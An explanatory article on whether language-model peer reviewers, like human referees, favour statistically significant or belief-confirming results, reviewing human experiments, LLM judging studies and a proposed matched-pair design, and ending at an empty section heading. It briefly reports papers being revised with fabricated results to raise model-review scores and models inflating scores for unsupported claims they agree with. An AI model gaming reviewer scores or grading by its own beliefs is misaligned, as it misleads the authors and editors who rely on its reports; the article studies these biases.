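# Do language-model peer reviewers prefer positive and belief-confirming results?

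## What is a positive-result preference, and how strong is it in human referees?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers in a field to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. A referee reads the manuscript, writes comments for the authors and the editor, and recommends acceptance or rejection, often with a numerical score. In principle, the score should depend on whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. But experiments since 1977 have found that human referees tend to rate the same study higher when its result is statistically significant or agrees with what they already think, although the size of the effect varies a good deal between experiments.

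Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of peer review. If they have picked up human referees' preference for positive results, the consequences could be larger than with any single referee, because one model can score thousands of papers with the same bias and some automated research systems learn from the scores.

### What a model reviewer does

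A model reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and, like a human referee, returns a written review, a score or an accept/reject recommendation. It is usually also given the venue's reviewing guidelines and a rating scale with each grade explained. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, date the first credible machine reviews of whole manuscripts to around 2023. Since then developers have built model reviewers in several ways. The simplest is to give a general-purpose model the paper and some instructions. OpenReviewer is a small Llama model further trained on 79,000 expert reviews. MARG uses several models, and a lead model assigns the paper's experiments, clarity and impact to different specialist models.

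CycleResearcher, another of these systems, also uses the score for training. One model writes papers, and a second model, trained to imitate human referees' scores, grades them. The first model is then trained to raise this grade, which serves as its reward.

The large conferences officially give models a smaller role. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where submissions had grown from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661. The organisers ran two policies. One banned language models from reviewing. The other let referees use them to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but not to find its strengths and weaknesses or judge its quality. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of referees under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to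 at least one forbidden use. Elsewhere models have more formal roles. At ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, a model commented on referees' reviews, and 27% of the referees who received comments revised their reviews. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has used models to look for flaws in submissions.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some of the papers and referees to the two policies. The mean scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32. But the mean could have stayed the same even if help from a model had raised the scores of papers with positive results and lowered those of papers with null results.

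### Null results, p-values and the 0.05 threshold

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) presented economists with an example study in two versions. Researchers give 594 high-school graduates from low-income families $8,000 each towards a year of college, give nothing extra to another 594, and later count how many in each group finish a bachelor's degree. The money raises the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 points in the other, against a rate of 17% among students who got nothing extra.

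Two groups of students never match exactly, so some difference would turn up by luck even if the money did nothing. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be, and here it is 2.9 points in both versions. The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as big as the one observed if the true effect were zero. It is about 0.02, or one time in fifty, for 6.6 points and 0.73 for 1.1 points. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A result that misses the threshold is a null result. Many machine-learning papers report no p-values, and there the counterpart of a null result is a new method that shows no improvement over the old one.

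A null result does not prove that there was no effect. In the null version, the usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, runs from roughly −4.6 to 6.8 points, which includes the 6.6 points of the positive version. The interval around 6.6 is just as wide. Because the two studies have the same design, number of students and precision, a referee who rates one as better work must be responding to something other than how the researchers did the study. The threshold for statistical significance is also less scientific than it looks, because it depends on how one weighs a false alarm against a missed discovery. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) treats that as a policy decision.

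### Three preferences that are easy to confuse

A referee might favour a paper because its result is significant, because the result confirms the authors' hypothesis, or because the referee already believed it. In much published research these reasons coincide, because the authors predict an effect and find it, and others in the field already expected it.

A null result can confirm a paper's hypothesis or match a reviewer's beliefs. A trial designed to show that a generic drug works as well as the branded one succeeds when it finds no meaningful difference, and a telepathy experiment that finds no effect agrees with what a sceptic already thinks. Here, a positive-result preference means giving a higher score because a result is significant or favourable to the paper's hypothesis, with the question, method, precision and writing held fixed. An agreement preference means giving a higher score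 because a finding matches what the reviewer already believes. Since an agreement preference can favour a null result, an experiment that tests only the effect of significance may miss it or mistake it for a preference against significant results.

Discounting a surprising result can be rational, because a reviewer with good reasons to think a claim is false also has some reason to doubt the study supporting it.

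### Measuring the preference with matched pairs

MacCoun borrows from the psychologists Hastie and Rasinski four ways to show that a judgement is biased. One can compare judges with each other, compare a judgement with the truth, show that a judge relies on a cue that should not count, or show that a judge neglects one that should. The second method is hard to use on referees because the true quality of a new paper is rarely known when they see it. Most experiments on referees therefore use the third. The experimenter prepares a matched pair, two versions of one paper that differ in a single feature, and checks whether the score changes.

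For n such pairs, with s⁺ the score of the positive version and s⁰ the score of the null version, the effect is the average difference:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (s⁺ᵢ − s⁰ᵢ)

If three papers score 7, 5 and 8 with positive results and 6, 5 and 6 with null ones, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, and Δ is one point. A reviewer who is generous to everybody adds the same amount to both versions' scores, which does not change Δ. Because rating scales differ, researchers often divide Δ by the standard deviation of the scores, the usual measure of their spread, and report the result as a percentage.

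A human referee who saw both versions would guess the purpose of the experiment at once. Experimenters therefore usually give each referee one version at random and compare the averages of the two groups. This takes many referees because some are much harsher than others. A model reviewer can score both versions in separate sessions without remembering the other. Its scores may still vary from run to run, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence.

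Comparing scores across existing papers would take much less work, but it cannot isolate the effect of significant results, because studies with such results may also have larger samples, better questions or more experienced authors. Selection also starts long before referees see a paper. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) used journal submission records and found that test statistics already bunch in initial submissions. Referees' recommendations in its data do become more favourable with statistical significance, but that association across different papers cannot show what the referees were responding to.

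Statistical adjustment can't always settle whether there is a preference for positive results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal JAMA between 1996 and 1999. Trials with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as those without. After adjustment for study characteristics and quality, the odds ratio was 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. That range includes a slight preference for negative results, no preference, and nearly doubled odds for positive ones.

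Comparing only published papers adds another problem, because it can hide a preference for positive results. If journals demand more of null results before publishing them, the null papers that get through will be better than average. They might then score as well as the positive ones.

### Referees and results they believe

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) was the first study to apply the method to referees. Mahoney asked 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a journal committed to behaviourist psychology, to assess a short manuscript for a planned volume. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest in puzzles later. Critics of behaviourism said that it did, which behaviourists denied.

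All referees read the same introduction and method. Mahoney created the positive and negative versions by swapping the labels and data of two curves, so that in one version rewarded children kept their interest and in the other they lost it. Two more versions had ambiguous results with a discussion that leaned one way or the other, and one version had no results. Sixty-seven referees replied, and Mahoney converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 6.

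| Version of the manuscript | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results support the behaviourist view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results contradict it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The method column is the most informative, because the method was word for word the same in every version. Referees rated it 1.8 points lower, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, when the results went against their school. "Positive" in this experiment means agreeable to behaviourists, and both the positive and negative versions reported a clear effect, so Mahoney measured a preference for agreement, not for significance. The ambiguous versions got the lowest ratings whatever their discussion argued, so referees seem to have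 disliked an unclear result even more than an unwelcome one.

A typing error in the method section gave the number of children as eight, which cannot be divided into three equal groups, while the results table showed twelve. Three of the 12 referees whose views the results supported noticed the error (25%), compared with ten of the 14 whose views the results contradicted (71.4%). The groups were small, but the difference passes the usual significance test.

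The small groups are the main reason to be cautious about the whole study. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that a few unusually lenient or severe referees could have moved a group's average, and that Mahoney did not report whether the groups were alike at the start. Referees who read the same version also disagreed widely. They expected their ratings of the method to correlate at 0.69 with their colleagues' ratings, but the actual correlation was 0.03. Mahoney also inferred referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and some may not have held the expected view. Boudreau therefore reads the experiment as an important precursor that shows the bias is possible but does not establish how large it is.

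Jonathan Koehler examined the role of belief more directly in two 1993 studies. In the first, as MacCoun describes it, he instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in participants, then had them rate studies of high or low quality. They gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with their beliefs, and the gap was wider when the beliefs were strong. Because Koehler instilled the beliefs himself, differences in expertise between people with opposing views cannot explain the result.

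Koehler's second study tested parapsychologists and organised sceptics, who had held their views for years. He sent each a description of a ganzfeld experiment, a telepathy test in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify an image that someone else is looking at. The experiment's result was either positive or negative, and its quality was either good or bad. Quality depended on such things as the method of randomisation and whether the judges were blind to the right answer. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a blog post by ersby (2013), reports that questionnaires went to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, and that they rated the study on seven-point scales.

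Both camps in Koehler's study preferred the experiment whose result agreed with their beliefs. The effect was stronger among the sceptics, though only at marginal significance (p below 0.10). Because the sceptics favoured the null result, a general liking for positive results cannot explain their preference. Their ratings are therefore good evidence that people prefer results that agree with their beliefs, separately from any preference for positive results.

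Other work that MacCoun reviews suggests that such a gap arises because people read more closely when they dislike the conclusion. Edwards and Smith found in 1996 that people spent longer examining evidence against their prior beliefs, especially when they had strong feelings about the issue. This fits the findings on the typing error in Mahoney's manuscript, which was in every referee's copy. MacCoun adds that the effect is robust among people with extreme views but hard to reproduce among moderates, so studies of behaviourists and parapsychologists are probably a poor guide to the average referee on an average topic.

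### Referees and significant results

In an experiment run in 2008 and 2009 and published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues tested how statistical significance itself affects referees, on a much larger scale. They wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, one reporting that the treatment made a difference on the main outcome and the other reporting no difference. Two orthopaedic journals sent 238 referees one version each, chosen at random, and 210 returned a review. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version.

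The experimenters had also planted errors in both versions. Referees found an average of 0.85 errors in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one, and they scored the identical methods section 7.53 in the null version and 8.24 in the positive one. So the pattern that Mahoney had found by accident, through a typing error and with 26 referees, also appeared in a deliberate test with 210. That test concerned a clinical question on which the referees had no school of thought to defend, or at least had not been selected for one.

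Psychologists showed a weaker effect. In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Elson, Huff and Utz describe adding one invented abstract to the real submissions for a 2015 conference they were organising. The science blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that 127 referees read it with either a significant or a nonsignificant result. The significant version scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039). The organisers called this a small bias and thought it unlikely to have changed many acceptance decisions.

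Neuroskeptic, the keynote speaker at that conference, gives reasons why the figure could be too high or too low. A 300-word abstract offers little to judge besides the result, and this may have inflated the effect. But the community favored open science, and its members had heard a lot about publication bias and may have been trying to counteract it.

The most detailed measurements come from Chopra and colleagues, whose student-aid example appeared above. In 2022 they invited 14,087 researchers at leading economics departments to an online survey, and 480 completed it. Each respondent read four short descriptions of studies. The experimenters randomly assigned each description a main result that was either large and significant or close to zero, and kept the sample size and standard error the same. They also varied the fictional authors' seniority and university to make the survey's purpose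 harder to guess.

Economists rated a study's quality 37.3% of a standard deviation lower when it had a null result (confidence interval 25% to 49.6%). That is less than half the drop in Mahoney's method ratings, and it comes from a far larger sample. They rated the study's importance 32.5% of a standard deviation lower, and forecast that its chance of publication in a named journal would be 14.1 percentage points lower, a cut of about a quarter. The quality rating is the closest human counterpart to a model reviewer's score, because it is the respondent's own judgement rather than a forecast of what other people would do. Editors showed about the same penalty as PhD students, so inexperience does not explain it, although only 7.2% of the sample, about 35 people, were editors.

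Chopra and colleagues then tested whether the penalty depended on what experts in the field had predicted, by including expert forecasts in some descriptions. When the experts had predicted a large effect, a null result's estimated chance of publication fell by a further 6.3 points, whereas it should have risen if referees valued surprise. A forecast of no effect did not reduce the penalty. Defying the forecast in either direction made no detectable difference to the quality rating, but the estimate for null results that did so was so imprecise that a fairly large increase or decrease remains possible.

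How uncertainty was reported mattered more. Some respondents saw the standard error and others saw the p-value, which convey much the same information. With p-values, the quality penalty was larger by 34.4% of a standard deviation. If the two groups were about equal in size, this implies a penalty of roughly 20% of a standard deviation for respondents who saw standard errors and 55% for those who saw p-values. The estimated extra loss in expected publication chances was 3.7 points, but its confidence interval included zero.

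Readers may mark down null results because a null result can be a legitimate sign of hidden faults, such as careless measurement. Chopra and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that readers mistake an estimate near zero for an imprecise one. In a second experiment, they asked 95 graduate students and early-career economists how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The precision was the same in both versions, and respondents had the information they needed to judge it, but they rated the null results as less precise by 126.7% of a standard deviation. This gap was more than three times as large as the one in quality ratings. Part of the penalty therefore looks like a mistake in statistical reasoning.

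## Do model reviewers favour statistically significant results?

Only one published experiment appears to have made a model reviewer choose between a significant study and a nonsignificant one. It dates from May 2023 and used a single pair of abstracts. A much larger experiment from 2024 is less directly relevant because it tested language models on what p-values mean.

### Two studies of coffee and walking speed

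Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote ten pairs of research abstracts, each with one abstract that they considered clearly better, and asked GPT-4 which one a conference should accept. Both abstracts in one pair described an experiment on coffee and walking speed. Researchers randomly assigned participants to drink a typical amount of coffee or avoid it, tracked their walking by phone for three weeks, and compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks instead of averages. The study with 342 participants reported no evidence of an effect (p = 0.05001), while the study with 212 participants reported a statistically significant effect (p = 0.04999).

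GPT-4 chose the smaller, significant study in all three runs. Liu and Shah considered the larger one better, and arithmetic shows why. Neither abstract gives the effect size, but the p-value and the number of participants roughly determine it. With n people split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is about 2/√n standard deviations of walking speed, and a p-value of 0.05 puts the estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table treats the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of averages, which is close enough here.

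| | Larger study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 342 | 212 |
| p-value | 0.05001 | 0.04999 |
| Surprise if coffee has no effect | 4.3216 bits | 4.3222 bits |
| Implied effect, in standard deviations | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 95% confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.42 | just above 0 to 0.54 |
| Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 | 79% | 59% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, puts a p-value of 0.05 at about 4.3 bits of surprise, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss coming up heads. That is roughly four heads in a row. It adds that such a p-value can favour an effect over no effect by at most about 2.5 to 1. Both coffee studies are therefore weak evidence, and their p-values differ by less than a thousandth of a bit. If their effects point the same way, chance could also easily explain the difference between their estimates.

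The larger study has the narrower interval and was more likely to detect a real effect. Both advantages come from its design, so a reviewer who judges the quality of a study's methods should prefer it.

There is a weak case for the smaller study. The same p-value from more people implies a smaller effect, so the larger study is slightly weaker evidence that coffee does anything. For someone who expected an effect of around 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, the smaller study would favour an effect by about 2.0 to 1 and the larger by about 1.9 to 1.

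GPT-4 did not make that argument in the answer that Liu and Shah print. It recommended the significant study because, it wrote, statistical significance often determines the strength of a result. It added that the two p-values were very close and that the larger study might have more statistical power, but said that this did not change its conclusion under the acceptance criteria.

### The limits of one pair

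The prompt's criteria are one reason for caution. Liu and Shah told GPT-4 to accept the paper with "the stronger results", defined this as the greater scientific contribution, and said that nothing else counted. Such an instruction may lead a model to look at the outcome first. GPT-4 might have answered differently if asked which study had the sounder method.

The coffee abstracts also differ in both sample size and significance. This makes GPT-4's choice more striking, since the null study's larger sample should have counted in its favour, but it also means that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of significance. Even with matched abstracts, a forced choice would not show how strong the preference was. A reviewer who would score the two studies 6.01 and 6.00 chooses the same one as a reviewer who would score them 9 and 3.

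The order of the abstracts may also have mattered, since the one with the significant result came second. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites several studies in which the order of two texts affected a model's choice between them. GPT-4 chose the first abstract in all three runs of another pair, so it did not simply favour whichever came last, but Liu and Shah do not report results for the coffee pair in reverse order.

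Running the same pair three times adds little. A reviewer that chose at random would pick the significant study three times running in one case out of eight. Even a thousand runs would only establish what GPT-4 does with these two abstracts. Suppose an experimenter scores n matched pairs and runs each version k times. The variance of the average difference Δ is then

Var(Δ) = (τ² + 2ω²/k) / n

where τ² is how much the true difference varies from one pair of papers to another, and ω² is how much a score varies when the model reads the same text again. More runs shrink only the second term. With n = 1, all of τ² remains, so nobody can tell whether coffee and walking speed is a typical case.

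*ReviewerGPT?* also gave GPT-4 two abstracts reporting the same coffee study, with 1,332 participants and a p-value of 0.35. The first reported no evidence of an effect, while the second claimed to have proved that coffee has none. GPT-4 consistently chose the first and correctly explained that failing to find an effect does not prove its absence. The interpretation was not the only difference, because only the first abstract described the study as preregistered. Still, GPT-4 could evidently recognise a careful null result as good work when the alternative was a careless one.

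The other item comes closer to flipping a result. Liu and Shah wrote a short paper that trains a classifier to tell master's students' writing from PhD students'. The paper states that accuracy above chance shows a difference in style and that anything else shows there is none. The second inference is a fallacy, because the classifier may just be poor. When the paper reported 50% accuracy, GPT-4 caught the fallacy in all nine responses. When it reported 80%, GPT-4 caught it in three of nine, all with a prompt that presented the paper a few sentences at a time.

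Emerson's orthopaedic referees likewise found about twice as many planted errors in a null manuscript as in a positive one. But the two versions of the writing paper are not equally flawed, because only the 50% version's conclusion depends on the fallacy. Liu and Shah suggest a further explanation, that the faulty step comes at the very end of the 50% version.

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also a poor guide to current AI reviewers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Better reviews can still favour significant results, but we can't assume that a current model would make the same choice as GPT-4.

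### Jumps at 0.05 and 0.10

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested far more models with far more trials. Dichotomania is the habit of treating results on either side of a significance threshold as different in kind. McShane and Gal had already found it in medical researchers, psychologists, economists and, to a lesser degree, statisticians. In August and September 2024, the team put the same three questions to twelve models: five versions of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, three of Gemini from 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro, and four of Claude from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied the p-value and ran every combination 100 times.

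In the first question, cancer patients who wrote about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average, and those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5 months. The models had to pick the most accurate summary from four options. The right answer is that the first group lived longer on average, whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. When each option began with a reminder that it concerned only the patients in the study, every ChatGPT version except GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always got this right.

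Without the reminder, the models did much worse. GPT-4o's answers changed at a p-value of 0.05 and changed even more at 0.10. In about 3,000 trials per model, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the groups were no different 1,566 times, Gemini 1.5 Pro 770 times and GPT-4 Turbo 588 times.

The second question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, and asked which drug would give a new patient the better chance. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, or 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. Yet the models almost always answered Drug A at 0.049 and very seldom at 0.051, according to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an account of the research from McShane's business school. Answering that the better drug "cannot be determined" because 97% is not certainty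 would be defensible only if the models gave that answer at both p-values. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model that did well on this question, and only under the basic prompt.

The third question was which drug to recommend to physicians. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku did well, but the answers of both Gemini 1.5 models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet still changed sharply at p = 0.05. Human researchers had also done better when making a decision than when making a prediction.

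McShane and colleagues expected a warning to reduce the jumps, so they added the six principles from the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values to some prompts and only the third principle to others. The third principle says that conclusions should not rest solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Neither addition reduced the jumps, and Claude 3 Haiku's answers on the drug prediction jumped at 0.05 only when the prompt included the principles. The team suspects that mentioning p-values and thresholds makes models give them more weight. Even in a few trials that omitted the p-value, GPT-4o's responses criticized the summary for not mentioning whether the difference was significant.

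Larger and newer models were not reliably better. On the survival question, the oldest and smallest Gemini did best in its family, and so did the smallest Claude without the reminder. The team later tested o3-mini, a model released in January 2025 that works through a problem before answering. Its answers changed sharply at the 0.05 threshold on both drug questions, and it did worse on the survival question than every ChatGPT version except GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, some errors look more like noise than an imitation of human researchers. At the 0.10 threshold, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus sometimes moved in the opposite direction from that expected from dichotomania.

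Nobody seems to have repeated these questions on the models of late 2026. The nearest recent evidence is from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol real experimental results in biology and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Both models usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than a constant answer of 50%, and they changed their estimates more than the evidence justified. These much stronger models still had trouble weighing statistical evidence, but the experiment did not test for a jump at p = 0.05.

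### Misreading a result and marking down a paper

A model that treats p = 0.051 as proof of no effect has misunderstood the finding, but it may still give the paper a high score, because a well-run study that rules out an effect can be worth publishing. In the dichotomania questions, models were not asked how good a study was, and the short summaries they read contained almost no detail about methods.

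A model may also read the statistics correctly and still prefer the significant paper because it predicts that a selective conference would favour it. GPT-4 seems to have done this with the coffee abstracts, since it noted that the p-values were close but still chose the significant study.

A model reviewer might also overrate null results if it misreads p-values. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an AI data-analysis agent that seemed to take high p-values as a sign of strong significance.

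Chopra and colleagues measured economists' judgements of quality and of precision separately, but no comparable pair of measurements exists for model reviewers. The jumps at 0.05 make it more plausible that model reviewers prefer positive results, because a reviewer who sees two nearly identical results as opposites has a basis for preferring one of them. The jumps don't show how large that preference would be.

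### The missing experiment

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have given a model reviewer two versions of a full manuscript that differ only in whether the main result is significant. Some papers nevertheless treat the answer as known. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that models inherit from their training data, but doesn't test it. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, makes a similar argument and acknowledges that it lacks empirical validation. Lee proposes asking models to forecast the success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available when the trials began. That would measure optimism about outcomes rather than bias in reviewing, since a model could forecast perfectly and still mark down every paper with a null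 result.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) changed one element of a paper's research logic at a time and compared the reviews and scores before and after. An experiment on significance would use the same basic method, changing the main result while keeping the sample and standard error fixed, as in the student-aid example. In a machine-learning paper, the experimenter would lower the new method's accuracy to that of the old one and keep the same spread across repeated runs.

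The edit would have to change every table, figure and sentence that depends on the result, or the reviewer might penalise the paper for contradicting itself. *Review Arcade* (2026) had papers revised repeatedly in response to model reviews. It found, unexpectedly, that edits such as fabricated results did not raise scores sharply, and suggests that changes to the methods may have introduced inconsistencies. One remedy is to start half the pairs from papers with positive results and half from papers with null results. If a positive result raises a paper's score by Δ points and editing lowers it by e, the first half will show a difference of Δ + e and the second half Δ − e, and the average of the two is Δ.

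The positive and null versions of a paper also have to match in wording. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that cautious wording alone lowered scores by 0.39 points on average, and authors tend to describe null results cautiously. In *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score conference abstracts from 1 to 100, and removing the numbers from the abstracts lowered their scores by 1.97 points. A null version that left out its effect sizes would therefore lose points even if the model had no bias against null results.

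The reviewer should score the method separately from the contribution, because a null result may reasonably make a paper less important in some fields but doesn't change the quality of its method. A third version with the results removed, like the one Mahoney used, would show whether the reviewer raises scores for significant results or lowers them for null ones. Some pairs should report p-values and others only standard errors, since that choice made a large difference to economists. The papers should come from several fields, because finding that a drug does not work is useful in medicine, while a machine-learning method that brings no improvement may seem to contribute nothing. The papers should be too new to have been in the models' training data, and the models should be ones that authors and conferences now use.

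The number of pairs depends on how small an effect matters. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) made targeted changes to papers' contribution, soundness and presentation, and these moved the overall rating by only 0.04 to 0.07 points on a ten-point scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs about

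n = 7.85 × σ² / Δ²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between versions. If σ is one point, an effect of 0.07 points takes about 1,600 pairs. A penalty like the economists', 37.3% of a standard deviation, would take fewer than 60 if the scores themselves also have a standard deviation of one point.

Scoring both versions in each of 1,600 pairs five times would take 16,000 reviews per model. This is feasible, since King and Worthington report that AAAI-26, a large artificial-intelligence conference, added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Most of the work would be editing the manuscripts and checking that only the result had changed.

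## Do model reviewers favour findings they already believe?

Language models tend to give higher marks to claims that fit their training, even when told to judge only how well the claim is argued. Most of the evidence comes from single sentences, essays and debates, and the closest experiment on real papers gave the model its beliefs in the prompt. Models also often adopt a verdict suggested by a note in the prompt. This is a separate weakness from favouring claims they agree with, because the suggested verdict concerns the quality of the work and may have nothing to do with what the model believes about the subject.

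### Claims with no argument to grade

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, built to separate a model's beliefs from the quality of an argument. Some claims were misinformation, some were harmful, such as stereotypes about a group, and the rest were matters of opinion. The arguments took opposing sides in matching form and ranged from bare assertions to well-crafted cases. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Most were small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, but GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek v3.2 were also included.

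The bare assertions are the clearest test because they contain no argument to grade. In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 but gave the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. It justified the 6 by saying the sentence relied on evidence and scientific consensus, although the sentence cites neither. Human raters gave both versions a 1. Under the first of four prompts, every model scored denials of harmful claims higher on average than the claims themselves, by between 0.78 points (Qwen3-4B) and 2.56 points (Aya-Expanse-8B). The largest average gap in any condition was about 3.4 points.

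Zahraei and colleagues found that a bare assertion in line with a model's training could outscore a well-crafted argument against it. None of the four prompts they tested removed the gap in scores for misinformation or harmful claims, and the prompt that told models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed widened it in 35–43% of conditions.

The human raters did not treat truth as part of what makes a claim persuasive, even though nobody who knows that bleach is poisonous will believe it cures anything. Truth also cannot explain why Gemma-2-9B gave a 7 to a sentence saying that Black people should be allowed to own property and a 1 to the same sentence about white people.

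The team also read the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion at 5 or more. In 88% of these cases the model acknowledged that the claim lacked evidence and gave the high score anyway, usually because the claim was generally accepted. In another 11% it appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited studies that were not mentioned in the text. The 88% is a share of the inflated scores, so it does not measure how often models inflate scores. Still, it suggests that a model reviewer could correctly list a paper's missing controls and then score the paper as if they didn't matter.

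### Beliefs about an invented person

With real claims, it can be hard to tell whether a model is responding to its training or to the truth. Zahraei and colleagues therefore invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. The score it gave the unsupported claim that Anvik is honest rose from 1 to 6, while the score it gave one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 836 documents criticising him. Its score for the claim that he is a criminal rose from 1 to 7, and its score for the claim that he is compassionate fell from 7 to 1.

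These are the most extreme cases. The team reports average changes of 1.0 to 1.7 points, still a lot on a seven-point scale. Since Anvik does not exist, the trained models cannot have become better informed about him, so the training must have caused the change. The logic resembles that of Koehler's first experiment, in which he instilled the beliefs himself. However, the training was much heavier than a passing mention in a model's data, with 40 passes through the praising documents and up to 500 through the critical ones. The two training experiments also used different methods, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

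The preference stage of ordinary training seems to widen the gap. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, trained it first to imitate example answers, then to prefer better-rated answers, and finally to earn rewards on tasks that a program can check. Zahraei and colleagues tested the model after each stage. Under the first prompt, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points after imitation, 3.29 after preference training and 3.14 after the final stage. For harmful claims, it was 1.97, 2.44 and 2.38.

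Preference training widened the two gaps by about a third and a quarter, respectively, and the last stage barely changed them. The team attributes the gaps to the training data rather than the objective, since they persist through all three stages. That inference seems too strong, because both the data and the objective change from one stage to the next.

### Essays, debates and fact-checking

Reviewing a paper involves more than rating one sentence. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on three longer tasks, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the first, the models graded well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In the second, they judged debates in which both sides' speeches had the same structure, and the team swapped the order of the speakers to rule out order effects. In the third, they checked a claim against an authoritative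 document that supported it.

| Model | Gap on bare claims | Gap on well-written essays | Gap in debates | Document overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

The first three columns show how many points higher the acceptable side of a harmful claim scored than the other side. The last column covers misinformation and shows how often a model rejected a claim that the document supported. All four models favoured the side they agreed with in every task, but the size of the effect on one task is of little use for predicting its size on another. The models' gaps are almost equal on bare claims but differ by a factor of 14 on essays. These figures can't be used to work out how many points a model reviewer would take off a paper with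 an unwelcome finding.

Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, OLMo's gap in debates about harmful claims grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents a related failure in models that mark answers against a supplied reference answer. The models' own knowledge also interfered with their marking, and common changes to the prompt did not fix it.

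Some of this may come from difficulty in judging arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models strong and weak arguments for and against a policy, with the strength of each already established in human studies. On drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small showed some ability to tell which side had the stronger arguments. On the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. But poor judgement alone would produce errors in both directions, whereas the errors Zahraei and colleagues found consistently favoured the side that fits the models' training.

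### Sociology papers and assigned beliefs

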